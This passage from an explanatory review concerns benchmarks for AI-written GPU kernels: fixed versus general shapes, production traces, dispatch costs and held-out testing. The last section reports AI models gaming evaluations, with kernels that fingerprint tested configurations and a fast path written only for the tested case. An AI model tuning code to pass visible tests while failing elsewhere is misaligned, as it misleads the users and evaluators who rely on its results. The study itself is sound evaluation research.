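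Another concern is that Cursor with Opus 4.6, one of the eight combinations under test, also wrote the held-out shapes. A model may be better at avoiding the mistakes it thinks of testing for, but the results show little sign of this. An appendix to the paper ranks that combination first in PyTorch-to-HIP, with 92%, but Codex is close behind, and other combinations did best on the other two task types. All agents also faced the same shapes.

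It is harder to tell whether the shapes are realistic. AMD released the script that generates them but not the shapes themselves, so outsiders cannot check how many would occur in practice. In the running example, a prime M is normal, but a prime K would be unusual, because model designers tend to make K a multiple of a large power of two. The published results do not separate failures by category of shape, so readers cannot tell a kernel that fails at a plausible M from one that fails at an implausible K.

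The most serious objection is that the agents were never told that sizes outside the tests count. The prompt that Younesian and colleagues publish for a Triton task requires "functional equivalence to the original code" and an unchanged function signature, but does not mention other sizes. Functional equivalence could mean matching the original on every input it accepts, but an agent used to fixed-shape tasks could reasonably assume that only the test shapes matter.

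This matters more for judging the agent than for judging the kernel. A kernel that stops at 37 channels is an unsafe replacement for one that does not, whether or not its author broke a rule. The failure would count as the agent's mistake only if the task included a sentence such as "the kernel must be correct at every size the original supports, including sizes not in the tests." Running the same agents with and without that sentence would show how many failures come from an unclear task. However, a clear rule may not prevent such failures, since Gallego's tasks had one and Claude Opus 4.7 still wrote its fast path only for d = 2.

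## The view that tasks should use the shapes and weights of real workloads

A company that runs a language model doesn't have to guess which sizes its kernels will receive. The model's architecture fixes N and K, and the serving software can record M for every call. On the third view, a task should take its sizes from such records and weight each one by the computing time it uses. What a kernel is worth to the company is the time it saves:

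time saved = sum over all shapes of: number of calls × (old time − new time)

A shape that never occurs adds nothing to this sum, however fast the kernel is there.

Suppose a server holds the 4096 × 4096 weights of the running example and answers one user at a time. The user sends a prompt of 512 tokens, and the model generates 500 more, one by one. The server runs the multiplication once with M = 512 and 500 times with M = 1. At the roofline, the prompt takes 17 microseconds and the reply takes 5,000, so M = 1 accounts for over 99% of the time. A second server answers 128 such users together. If it processes their prompts separately and then generates one token for every user at each step, it spends 2.2 milliseconds at M = 512 and 5.3 at M = 128. Neither server runs M = 4096, the size in KernelBench's task. The two servers run the same model but need different kernels, so nobody could work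 out the right sizes from the operator alone.

Recorded calls support the claim that a deployed model fixes most sizes. For *FASTKERNELS*, a benchmark led by researchers at the software company Snowflake, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on public datasets and logged every call to the operators they study. The 12.4 million calls used only about 87,700 distinct combinations of settings and inputs, and half of the operators had seven or fewer. The operators with thousands of combinations were those whose sizes depend on the number of tokens in each step, such as linear layers and some forms of attention.

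### Google's evolved rule for tile sizes

The main industrial example comes from Google. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program. An evaluator scores each version, and the better ones become starting points for further changes. One program it improved belongs to a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models on its own TPU chips.

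For each input shape, someone or something has to choose the kernel's tile size. Engineers usually do this in one of two ways. Autotuning tries many tile sizes on one shape and keeps the fastest, but it has to run again whenever a researcher changes the shape. A heuristic is a rule that computes the tile size from the shape, so it works immediately for any input. Writing a good one is hard, because the best tile depends on the chip's memory, on the operations around the multiplication and on details of the compiler. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the heuristic. In outline, with made-up names, the program looks like this:

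```
def choose_tiles(m, n, p):          # AlphaEvolve rewrites this part
    ...
    return tile_m, tile_n, tile_p

def matmul(A, B):                   # this part stays the same
    tiles = choose_tiles(rows(A), columns(A), columns(B))
    return tiled_matmul(A, B, tiles)
```

The researchers automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes as targets during the search and the other half to test whether the resulting rule worked more generally. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the evolved rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google now uses the evolved rule in production.

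The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time, since a kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 19% of its own time. The 1% is more informative because it weights each shape by how often training used it. Novikov and colleagues don't state whether the 23% average is weighted the same way, or whether it comes from the evaluation half alone. They also don't list the shapes. Both halves came from the same users, so the test covers other sizes in current use but not the sizes of a future model.

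#### Why a rule differs from a kernel

A search that rewrites only the tile rule, not the kernel itself, can make the kernel slow or choose a tile too large for the chip's memory, but it can't break the kernel by changing the formula it computes. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the result as correct by construction. The rule also returns a tile size for shapes nobody collected.

This removes much of the conflict between the first two views. The kernel stays correct on every size it accepted before, while the search for speed focuses on the sizes people use. But the rule can only choose among options the kernel already offers, so it couldn't have fused the five operations in KernelBench's problem 92, for example, or fixed a loop at 64 steps.

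AlphaEvolve's other kernel result, by contrast, is for a single configuration, taken from a transformer that Google runs at scale on GPUs to answer requests. The system edited the code that Google's compiler had produced for FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the first figure as "up to a 32.5% speedup" and doesn't mention that it covers one configuration.

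Verifying correctness took more work in this case. The researchers checked every proposed edit against the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Neither document reports the final version's speed at another configuration, so the 32% applies only to a fixed shape, though that shape came from a real service rather than a benchmark designer.

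Google's cloud customers can now run the same kind of search with AlphaEvolve, using their own code and a function that scores it, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). To score a kernel, that function has to run it on some set of shapes, so each customer has to decide which shapes to include.

### A kernel for one of Meta's models

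Meta uses AI systems to write kernels for its more than 1,500 ad-ranking models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by its engineers, criticizes existing benchmarks for using static shapes, because batch sizes and sequence lengths vary in production. The kernel it documents in most detail is nonetheless narrowly specialized.

It computes a one-dimensional convolution, which slides small filters along a sequence of a user's past actions. The production shape has a batch of 2,048 sequences, 96 channels in and out, and a length of 200. The engineers compared the kernel with PyTorch's own one-dimensional convolution and with a common workaround, which treats the sequence as an image in order to use NVIDIA's faster routine for two dimensions. These are some of their FP16 results on an H100:

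| Batch | Channels in and out | Length | Speedup over PyTorch's convolution | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (production) | 96 | 200 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 64 | 96 | 200 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 64 | 512 | 2.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 256 | 1024 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 768 | 1024 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The kernel gains mostly by skipping steps that rearrange the data in memory before and after the convolution. PyTorch's version launches five kernels, the workaround four and Meta's two. The amount of rearranging grows in proportion to the number of channels, while the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of that number. At 768 channels, each position needs 64 times as much arithmetic as at 96 but only eight times as much rearranging. NVIDIA's library is very efficient at the arithmetic, which probably explains why it is faster there.

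A test on held-out shapes would penalize this kernel heavily for the last row. That slowdown doesn't affect Meta as long as none of its models has such a layer, and the engineers call the specialization deliberate. They also keep the vendor's library as a fallback for when the generated kernel is slower, which can happen even close to the production shape. In FP32, with the same channels and length, the kernel is 1.30 times as fast as the workaround at a batch of 2,048 but takes 8% longer at a batch of 128.

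A workload includes the hardware as well as the shapes. Meta's system generated versions of this kernel for five chips. At the production shape, the speedup over the workaround ranged from 1.06× on AMD's MI350 to 4.71× on Meta's own MTIA chip, which has less mature ready-made libraries.

### How Atrex-Bench turns traces into tasks

Google and Meta each chose shapes for their own kernels, but people who build a public benchmark have to choose shapes for everyone who uses it. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* describes how Atrex-Bench takes its shapes from Alibaba's services.

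The researchers attached a tracer to running services without restarting them. For each kernel launch, the tracer combines the chip's record of when the kernel ran with information from the Python program, such as the operator and the number of tokens. The clusters had more than 10,000 accelerators of two types: NVIDIA's H20 and a chip from another manufacturer, which the paper calls XPU-A. The tracing produced 1,303 profiles covering about 20 models and four software libraries that run or speed up such models.

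These libraries use different names for kernels that do the same thing, so the researchers grouped the records by computation. This gave them 30 operators. They wrote a PyTorch reference for each and checked it against the production kernel.

They then reduced the recorded sizes to a manageable list. Sizes that a model's architecture fixes stay exact, while token counts go into buckets that range from a single token to a very long prompt. For the running example, with made-up numbers, the step might look like this:

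```
N, K in the trace:   4096, 4096
N, K in the task:    4096, 4096

M in the trace:      1  1  1  3  4  60  64  67  1000  1030
M in the task:       1  4  64  1024
```

The final list has 440 shapes, ranging from three for some operators to 56 for RMS normalization. Operators whose sizes vary more in use have more shapes, regardless of their weight.

Some of these shapes are partly reconstructed. When the trace lacked an operator's tensor sizes, the researchers took the fixed ones from the model's configuration and set the others to values typical of the deployment. They don't report how often they did this. Bucketing also discards detail that can affect speed. For example, running time jumps between M = 512 and M = 513, but a task with one shape per bucket can't include both.

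#### What the agent may see

Each problem consists of five files, of which the AI system sees three while it writes its kernel.

| File | Contents | Visible to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| reference.py | The PyTorch program to replace | Yes |
| input.py | Code that generates the test inputs | Yes |
| shapes.json | The shapes | Yes |
| metadata.json | The original kernel's source and its running time | No |
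| roofline.json | The shortest possible time for each shape | No |

The researchers hide the source so that the system can't look up the production kernel by name, and by default they also withhold web-search tools. They hide the roofline times so that the system can't fit its output to the scoring formula.

Showing the shapes follows from the third view, since an engineer at Alibaba would know them. But the benchmark doesn't test kernels on any other shapes. A kernel that works only on the 25 listed shapes of the main attention operator would get full credit, even though the next request could have a length that isn't on the list. FlashInfer-Bench's leaderboard protects better against this because it keeps some workloads hidden.

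Real traces contain problems that a designer probably wouldn't invent. One attention task has a single sequence of 65,556 tokens and 16 heads, with vectors of 72 numbers per head. Because 72 is not a power of two, it fits badly into the chip's matrix units, and the general-purpose production kernel reaches only about 36% of the roofline. Two AI systems wrote kernels for this exact shape that were 1.11 and 1.17 times as fast as the production kernel. A benchmark that used only vectors of 64 or 128 numbers would not have revealed this speedup.

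#### Sizes that depend on values

Atrex-Bench uses real shapes but generates the values in its tensors, and for some operators those values determine additional sizes. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a gate sends each token to a few of many expert networks. The number of tokens an expert receives is the M dimension of its matrix multiplication, and the layer's input shape doesn't determine it.

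Oliaro and colleagues measured how the choice of inputs affects the load on each expert in a layer that sends each token to eight of 128 experts. Random numbers at the gate spread the tokens almost evenly, real chat requests spread them less evenly, and sequences of random tokens spread them least evenly. Only four of the 16 busiest experts were the same for random tokens as for real requests. A kernel tuned on generated inputs may therefore be tuned for the wrong sizes even if every declared shape is correct. FastKernels can replay recorded inputs for such operators.

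### What happens inside a whole model

If the third view is right, a good score will translate into savings in production, and FastKernels tests this directly. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures, and each replacement has the same interface as the production module, so it can take that module's place in a running model.

The researchers tested five AI agents on operators from 11 of the models. For each operator, they selected up to five recorded configurations: the smallest, the median, the largest, and then the most frequent of the rest. An agent's kernel counted as a winner if it was correct on all of these and, on average, at least as fast as the production kernel. The researchers then installed each agent's winners in the full models and ran real requests.

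Four of the five agents achieved average speedups between 1.6x and 6.6x, depending on the agent and on whether the task was a single operation or a larger block. In whole models, all five agents averaged between 0.96x and 1.25x, even after the researchers removed kernels that crashed or made the output wrong. Each agent had produced two sets of winning kernels for each model, 110 sets in all, and only 22 of these (20%) ran correctly without changes.

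#### Why the speedups shrink

Most of the drop from 6.6 to 1.25 can be explained without shape, because an operator takes up only part of a model's running time. If an operator takes 10% of the time and becomes 6.6 times as fast, the whole model becomes only 1.09 times as fast. The operator would have to take about 24% of the time for the model to become 1.25 times as fast. Google's 23% became 1% for the same reason.

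This effect was also hard to see in the averages, because the kernel-level scores count every operator equally. A large gain on an operator that takes little time raises the score as much as an equal gain on one that takes up most of the model's running time. Oliaro and colleagues found the largest gains in models where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time, such as a 2.2-fold speedup for an image-detection model. In language-model serving, speeds stayed within 6% of those with the production kernels. These results are a good argument for using real weights along with real shapes, since an average weighted by running time would have been much closer to the speedup of the whole model.

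#### How many failures concern shape

The 20% figure comes from a strict test, because one bad kernel makes the whole set fail. The sets averaged about 14 kernels per model. If each kernel had an independent 89% chance of working, only about 20% of sets of 14 would run.

Oliaro and colleagues identified why they had to remove 245 kernels, counting a kernel again for each model and set in which it failed. Added up over the five agents, the causes were:

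| Cause | Kernels removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed on shapes that arose in the running model | 127 | 52% |
| Broke PyTorch's compiler, in some cases because a size was dynamic | 84 | 34% |
| Produced wrong outputs | 27 | 11% |
| Could not be imported | 4 | 2% |
| Hung | 3 | 1% |

Shape was involved in about half of the identified failures, and in some of the 84 compiler failures. For example, some kernels for rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position, were specialized to one batch size where the compiler needed a variable one. Other compiler failures had nothing to do with shape, such as those where kernels called C++ code that the compiler couldn't analyze. The published counts don't separate these two kinds of compiler failure. Some of the 127 crashes may have had an additional cause, such as an unexpected memory layout.

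This result is awkward for the third view because the agents were already working with real shapes. They had up to five configurations per operator, while some operators received thousands in use. A sample of real shapes can show an optimizer where speed matters but not every size at which the kernel has to work, so a task still needs to declare a shape family and test sizes outside the timed sample. Google's tile rule didn't have this problem because the search didn't change the code that had to be correct.

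A more careful process also prevented many of the failures. The agent KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds a planning stage and a review by a second model. On average, Claude Code's kernels were at least as fast as KDA's in the isolated tests. But after the removals, KDA's first set of kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

### Workloads change, and they belong to someone

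A trace describes the models running when it was recorded. The fourth row of the convolution table suggests that Meta's kernel could lose its advantage over the workaround if Meta replaced its 96-channel layer with one of 256 channels. The tile rule would handle new sizes without another search, though perhaps not as well as the old ones.

The surrounding software changes too. Oliaro and colleagues compared two releases of the serving program vLLM, 127 days apart. For the median model, throughput rose by 3% on NVIDIA's H200 and 7% on its newer B200. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, became 2.8 times as fast on the B200, so a speedup measured against the older release may no longer exist. Such changes make the weights out of date even if the shapes stay the same, because when one operator gets faster, the others take a larger share of the time.

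Alibaba's researchers plan to update Atrex-Bench regularly from new traces and to keep each released version unchanged. This is sensible, but scores will only be comparable within the same version.

The traces also represent one company's services. Atrex-Bench has no kernels for training, and its shapes come from chips with plenty of memory but limited computing power. About two thirds of the 440 shapes belong to operators that the researchers say come mainly from vLLM. Someone who trains models or serves a few users at a time needs other shapes. FastKernels avoids private data by running public models on public datasets. Others can therefore repeat the recording, but no actual service has exactly that mix of requests.

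Better data collection also wouldn't change the fact that people choose what to run partly according to which kernels are already fast. Model designers tend to avoid widths that are slow, and a service may cap batch sizes if large batches are slow. Those sizes then hardly appear in the trace, so a kernel that made them fast would get almost no credit, even if it would lead people to start using them.

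## How much speed a fixed shape buys and what generality costs

A task can reasonably require a kernel to handle a whole shape family if that kernel is only a few percent slower than one built for a single size, but the requirement defeats the purpose of the task if the kernel is half as fast. Comparing two kernels that differ only in whether their sizes are constants would measure the slowdown directly, but few published comparisons isolate that difference.

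### One kernel for all sizes or one for each

*Deep Learning Compilers* provides the cleanest comparison. It timed a chain of elementwise operations, which treat each number in a tensor separately, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The tensors had 1,024 columns and 2,304, 3,584, 5,632 or 7,168 rows, sizes that PyTorch's compiler had not yet compiled for. With static shapes, the compiler built a new kernel for each size, and the four first calls took 2.529 seconds in total. With the number of rows as a variable, the first call took 0.757 seconds, and the first call at each of the other three sizes took less than 0.2 milliseconds because the compiler reused the kernel. This dynamic kernel ran 3.2% to 10.8% slower than the specialized ones.

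Most of the benefit of compiling therefore doesn't depend on knowing the size. In a separate test at one fixed size, the compiled chain was 8.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, mainly because the compiler fused the operations. A kernel 10.8% slower than the compiled chain would still be 7.4 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. The slowdown may be larger for a kernel like the one for problem 92.

For matrix multiplication and attention, the same compiler gained almost no speed even with exact sizes. A block made mostly of two matrix multiplications went from 2.154 to 2.142 milliseconds, and an attention block went from 3.140 to 3.150. Both spend most of their time in library kernels that are already well optimized. This is weak evidence about specialization, because the compiler didn't attempt to generate faster multiplication code for those sizes.

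Kundu and colleagues gave an AI agent eight hours and a detailed guide to optimizing for the H100, and asked it for a kernel that multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16. The best kernel reached 766 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), 3.2% more than the 742 of NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Some of the gain came not from fixing the size but from keeping a transposed matrix from one call to the next, which helps only if the matrix stays the same. The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 produced the best kernel, while Kimi K3 leveled off near 718 TFLOPS, below cuBLAS. At a size that suits the hardware, a specialized kernel seems to be only slightly faster than a good general library.

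### Sizes that a general program handles badly

The gains can be much larger at awkward sizes. In *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed about 80,000 matrix shapes, based on industrial workloads, on Huawei's 24-core Ascend 910B chip. Their system, AdaptCore, averaged 90.96 TFLOPS, 27% more than the 71.50 TFLOPS averaged by Huawei's own library.

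One AdaptCore example has M = 3, N = 256 and K = 87,087. The output is so small that the library used only one of 24 cores. AdaptCore split the sums along K across all 24, and the time fell from 1,399 to 64 microseconds.

AdaptCore, however, chooses among general methods instead of using a fixed-shape kernel. It has four basic ways to tile a multiplication and a set of optional techniques, and it uses formulas to predict how long each valid combination will take for a given shape. It makes these predictions in advance, which takes about 10 milliseconds per shape, and stores the combination with the shortest predicted time in a table for the program to look up at run time. The 27% gain therefore comes from a better choice among general methods, and it supports dispatch more than single-shape tasks.

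*From Roofline to Ruggedness* (Chatterjee, 2026) shows how much speed is lost when a kernel isn't adapted to its input shape at all. It covers 32,768 shapes on Intel's Arc B580 GPU, with M, N and K each running from 128 to 4096 in steps of 128.

| Tiles available | Mean TFLOPS |
|---|---|
| 256 × 256 only (the default) | 41.2 |
| 128 × 128 only (the best single tile) | 44.6 |
| The fastest of six for each shape | 53.9 |

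Chatterjee reports a 31% improvement over the default tile. The best single tile is a fairer baseline, and a kernel that uses it for every shape gives up 17% of the available speed. None of the four main tiles was the fastest for more than 36% of the shapes. A dispatcher doesn't need many options, though. In a finer sweep along N, the best of four tiles averaged 85.4 TFLOPS and the best of six averaged 87.1.

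These figures probably understate the loss at irregular sizes. The main study used only multiples of 128, so 128 × 128 tiles were never partly filled at the edges.

### How many calls repay a specialized kernel

Specialization costs time before it saves any. In the elementwise test, each specialized kernel took 2.529 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.63 seconds to compile. If a program already has a dynamic kernel, the number of calls that repay another specialized one is:

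calls to break even = compile time ÷ time saved per call

A 5% gain on a 100-microsecond kernel saves 5 microseconds per call, so recovering the 0.63 seconds takes about 126,000 calls. The table below extends the calculation to other running times and to the slowest and fastest dynamic kernels in the test.

| Running time of the specialized kernel | Dynamic kernel 3.2% slower | 5% slower | 10.8% slower |
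|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1,980,000 calls | 1,260,000 | 585,000 |
| 100 microseconds | 198,000 calls | 126,000 | 59,000 |
| 1 millisecond | 19,800 calls | 12,600 | 5,900 |

Whether 126,000 calls is a lot depends on how often the shape comes up. Suppose a language model has 32 layers, each with one multiplication like the one in the running example, and generates 100 tokens per second for a single user. It then calls the kernel with M = 1 about 3,200 times per second. At the roofline, each call takes 10 microseconds, so a 5% gain breaks even after 1.26 million calls, which takes less than seven minutes.

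For a prompt of 1,733 tokens, by contrast, the server calls the kernel 32 times with M = 1733. Even if each call took 100 microseconds, the server would need almost 4,000 prompts of exactly that length to save as much time as it spent compiling the kernel. Compiling a kernel for every M from 1 to 8192 would take 86 minutes, and most of those kernels would probably never save as much time as they took to compile.

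The specialized kernel took slightly less time to compile than the dynamic one, so specializing adds no compile time for a program that only uses one input size, which is the case a fixed-shape task describes.

When an AI agent writes the kernel, it takes many more calls to recover the time spent, because a search takes far longer than a compilation. The agent's kernel for the 4096 × 4096 product saves 5.8 microseconds per call compared with cuBLAS. Recovering an eight-hour search takes about five billion calls, or ten days of continuous use on one GPU, not counting the cost of running the model. A company with thousands of GPUs could recover the time in minutes if they all ran this shape, but a separate search for each of 8,192 values of M would be impractical.

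### Buckets, padding, autotuning and dispatch

There are several compromises between using one kernel for all sizes and writing a separate kernel for each, and real systems often combine them.

#### Buckets

With buckets, the program supports a short list of sizes and rounds every input up to the next one. For M between 1 and 8192, it might work like this:

```
limits = [128, 256, 384, ..., 8192]         # 64 buckets

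def matmul(A, B):
    m = rows(A)
    if m > 8192:
        return matmul_any(A, B)             # fallback
    size = smallest_limit_at_least(m)
    C = kernels[size](add_zero_rows(A, size), B)
    return first_rows(C, m)
```

Each kernel in the list has a fixed M, so the compiler can specialize it fully. Compiling 64 kernels at 0.63 seconds each takes 40 seconds. Rounding M up to the next bucket adds no tiles, because each bucket spans 128 rows, the same height as the 128 × 128 tiles in the running example. For example, M = 2049 needs 17 rows of tiles with or without rounding.

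Wider buckets need fewer kernels but waste more work. With one bucket for each power of two, 14 kernels would cover the same range, but M = 2049 would round up to 4096. On an H100, that takes eight rounds of tiles instead of five. Rounding M = 1 up to 128 adds little time, because the product is memory-bound and its roofline time hardly rises.

#### Padding

The zero rows in this example are padding. They are harmless because each row of C depends only on the matching row of A. Padding K with zeros doesn't change the product either.

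Padding can also make a kernel faster, because a slightly larger multiplication sometimes finishes sooner than a smaller one. For each shape, Chatterjee searches a table of measured times for a faster shape that is at least as large in every dimension, and stores the result for use at run time. This reduced the mean time by 22.7% with the default tile, and by 10.4% when each shape already had its best tile. The comparison includes only multiplication times, so a program that first has to copy its matrices into larger buffers will gain less.

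Zhou and colleagues give an example with K = 16,991, an odd number that leaves the rows badly aligned in memory. AdaptCore rewrites one matrix with aligned rows, in a layout that suits the chip, before it multiplies, which reduced the time from 3,055 to 1,789 microseconds.

#### Autotuning keyed on size

GPT-5's Triton kernel for N = K = 4096, from the experiments by Xing and colleagues, is an autotuner with M as its key. It chooses among these four settings:

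| Rows of the tile | Columns | Step along K |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 64 |
| 64 | 256 | 64 |
| 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 128 | 128 | 128 |

The program stores the fastest candidate and uses it for every later call with the same M. The timing runs delay the first call at each new M, which could be a nuisance on a server that keeps receiving new prompt lengths. Using the bucket as the key instead of the exact M would limit the number of delays.

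An autotuner is also limited to the settings on its list. The four settings here all use tiles with at least 64 rows, so at M = 1 at least 63 rows of each tile are empty, and none of the settings splits the work along K. The kernel averaged only 0.2 times the speed of PyTorch and reached 0.6 times at best, so choosing well among the settings didn't make up for a slow basic design. The version by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leaves the choice to cuBLAS, ran at 0.97 times PyTorch's speed.

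#### Dispatch with a fallback

FlashInfer-Bench's dispatcher, apply(), replaces kernels in a running server without changes to the server's code. Before the server starts, apply() reads the benchmark's records and discards kernels whose errors are too large. It then makes a key from the features of each recorded workload, such as its shape, and stores the fastest kernel under that key. It compiles the most frequently chosen kernels in advance and the others on first use. At run time, it builds the same kind of key from the inputs and looks up the kernel, falling back to the server's original function if it finds none.

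Xing and colleagues measured how much time this step adds by having apply() replace a normalization kernel in Llama 3.1 8B with itself, so that any slowdown had to come from the dispatcher. Each call took 1 to 2 microseconds longer, and complete requests took less than 0.8% longer with 1, 16 or 64 requests at a time.

An extra 1 to 2 microseconds could add 10% to 20% to the time of a multiplication that takes 10 microseconds. Often the GPU won't have to wait, because the CPU can choose the next kernel while the GPU is running the previous one. A server can also record a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph and replay it without calling the dispatcher each time, which Xing and colleagues say makes the overhead negligible. But their test replaced only one type of kernel, so a server that sent every kernel through apply() could lose more than 0.8%.

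Choosing a slow kernel adds much more time than the lookup does. When the researchers substituted a slower normalization kernel written by GPT-5, request time rose 13%, from 934 to 1,055 milliseconds.

A task can therefore require correctness across a family without giving up much speed at the main shape. A guard and a fallback add at most a microsecond or two per call if the dispatcher is as efficient as apply(). High speed at every size is harder to achieve because someone has to write, tune and store several kernels.

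### Whether models use the sizes they receive

A fixed shape helps only if the AI system uses it. Redko and colleagues tested two models on softmax, matrix multiplication and a fused convolution at ten input sizes, requesting 20 kernels per size at each of three temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. At all three temperatures, the models mostly kept to the same few settings across sizes. The share of correct kernels also stayed about the same from the smallest size to the largest.

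To measure how much this habit slows a kernel, the researchers kept the kernel's algorithm fixed, searched by hand for the best settings at each size, and compared the result with the models' most common choice.

| Operation | Size | Models' usual setting | Best setting | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 256 × 4096 | 256 threads | 256 threads | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 1024 × 16384 | 256 threads | 1,024 threads | 1.76 |
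| Matrix multiplication | 32 × 32 × 32 | tiles of 32 × 32 × 32 | 16 × 8 × 64 | 1.03 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1024 × 1024 × 1024 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 32 × 64 × 16 | 1.66 |
| Matrix multiplication | 4096 × 4096 × 4096 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 × 64 | 1.67 |

The usual settings barely slow the kernels on small inputs, and they never slow the convolution by more than 3%. The slowdown on large inputs is substantial, but it isn't the average over all the kernels the models wrote, because only about a quarter of the matrix-multiplication kernels used a tile size of 32 along any given dimension. Part of the slowdown may also have little to do with the exact shape. It is almost the same at 1024 and 4096, which suggests that these tiles are too small for large matrices in general.

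Redko and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with Optuna, a standard parameter-search program, at tuning fixed kernels. Both had the same list of possible settings and 50 trials per workload. Optuna found the faster setting on 14 of 18 workloads. For matrix multiplication, its best kernels averaged 1.492 milliseconds, compared with 1.618 for the model's. The model mostly tried small tiles and never proposed one with more than 132 rows, while Optuna searched the whole range.

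Input size also mattered in another of their experiments. Models and a conventional autotuner, MetaSchedule, each optimized KernelBench problems in the intermediate language of the TVM compiler. They performed about equally well at the original sizes, but MetaSchedule did better on 65% to 71% of the kernels when the researchers shrank the inputs. The models may have been at a disadvantage because their training data probably contained little code in that language.

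The prompts in the ten-size experiment asked for a kernel in one attempt, without any measurements. Agents that can time their kernels sometimes adapt to the shape. Kundu and colleagues' agents, for example, used a table of library settings for 16 shapes and added an exception for M = 512, where a setting from the library's own suggestions worked better. Their solution beat NVIDIA's optimized baseline on 14 of the 16 shapes and was 1.06 times as fast overall.

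If a model writes the same kernel whatever the size, fixing the shape doesn't make the kernel faster, and requiring it to handle other sizes slows it little. The choice between a fixed shape and a range of sizes matters more for systems that measure and search, which are also the most likely to find the best kernels.

### The measurement that would settle the point

None of these studies directly compares the best fixed-shape kernel with the best general one for the same operation. An experiment could do so for the family N = K = 4096 with M from 1 to 8192. At perhaps 30 values of M, including some that the optimizer never saw, it would time three programs:

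- a kernel with every size as a constant, tuned for that value of M alone
- a single kernel with M as a variable and one tile
- a dispatcher with a handful of tuned kernels and a fallback, including the time it takes to choose

All three should start from the same source code, and the dispatcher's search budget should be no larger than the fixed-shape kernels' combined budget. The ratio of the first time to the third at each M would measure the slowdown from generality, and the second program would show how much dispatch reduces it. The experiment would also have to cover attention and a fused operation like problem 92, since the elementwise result may not hold for either.

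Zhou and colleagues have already collected much of the necessary data for matrix multiplication. They timed every valid combination of AdaptCore's methods on their 80,000 shapes and found that the system had picked the fastest for 64% of them. But they don't report how much slower its picks were on the other 36%. If those picks were nearly as fast as the best ones, a dispatcher can cover a very wide family of shapes with almost no loss of speed relative to the best kernels AdaptCore's methods can produce.

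## Why optimized kernels fail on held-out configurations: gaming, overfitting and hardware limits

A kernel that is fast in a benchmark's visible tests can be slow or wrong on a held-out configuration because its code singles out the tested inputs, or because its method suits only sizes or data like those in the tests. The speedup may also be small because the starting program already runs so close to the hardware's limit at the new configuration that no kernel could be much faster. An evaluator often can't distinguish these cases from a single held-out measurement, and so has to read the code and take further measurements.

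Slowdowns at new sizes are common even when no AI system is involved. In *A Few Fit Most*, Hochgraf and Pai (2025) examined CLBlast, a matrix library whose kernel settings come from an autotuner. On a Mali-G71 GPU, its default kernel reached less than 15% of the optimal speed for some matrices, including the running example with M = 512, because the settings were specialized for multiplying two 1024 × 1024 matrices. An autotuner can't cheat on purpose, and AI-written kernels can also fit a size badly without cheating, as with the few tile settings that Redko and colleagues saw repeatedly.

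Special code for particular shapes also does not always cause a slowdown. *ForgeStencil* (2026) describes an automated search for faster stencil programs, which update each point of a grid from its neighbors. Over 321 rounds, the search split its kernels into branches for different shapes. The average speedup over the best existing code was 4.11× on cubic grids and 4.04× on long slabs and thin boxes, which the tuning had not targeted. The weakest kernel on these untargeted shapes had a speedup of 2.70×, down from 3.42× on cubes.

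### Sixteen failures among 53 wins

The most detailed study of causes is Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the source of the earlier d = 2 fast-path example. It covers 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's GPU programming language. Twelve are cryptographic, and the other ten are the scientific computations from the earlier *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026).

Each task has a working kernel to start from, a few visible configurations (usually three) and one held-out configuration. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately. In each round, the model reads the specification, the best kernel so far and the results of its last attempt, including the running time and the fraction of the roofline reached at every visible configuration. It then writes one new kernel. The kernel's score is the geometric mean of its roofline fractions at the visible configurations, or zero if any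 output is wrong. The search keeps the new kernel only if it raises the score.

After the last round, the evaluator runs the final kernel and the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. The model never sees this result.

Gallego counts a run as a win if the final kernel's score is at least 1.05 times that of the starting kernel. Of 65 completed runs, 53 were wins. A win transfers if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 wins, 37 transferred, four of them helped by specifications that named the held-out configuration. An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, then read the code and records of the 16 wins that did not transfer and assigned each a cause, which Gallego reviewed.

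| Cause | Kernels | Speed on the held-out configuration (starting kernel = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting: code tuned for the tested configuration only | 9 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Wrong results in a branch the search never ran | 2 | Incorrect |
| A strategy that suits only the tested sizes or data | 3 | 0.94 to 1.02 |
| No room left on the hardware | 2 | 1.00 and 1.01 |

Most of these kernels lost their gains without becoming much slower than the program they replaced. Of the 14 that gave correct results, 12 ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times that program's speed. A kernel can also lose most of its speedup and still meet the threshold. One kernel by Opus fell from a speedup of 44.0 to 4.80 and counts as transferred, while another fell from 1.26 to 1.00 and counts as a failure.

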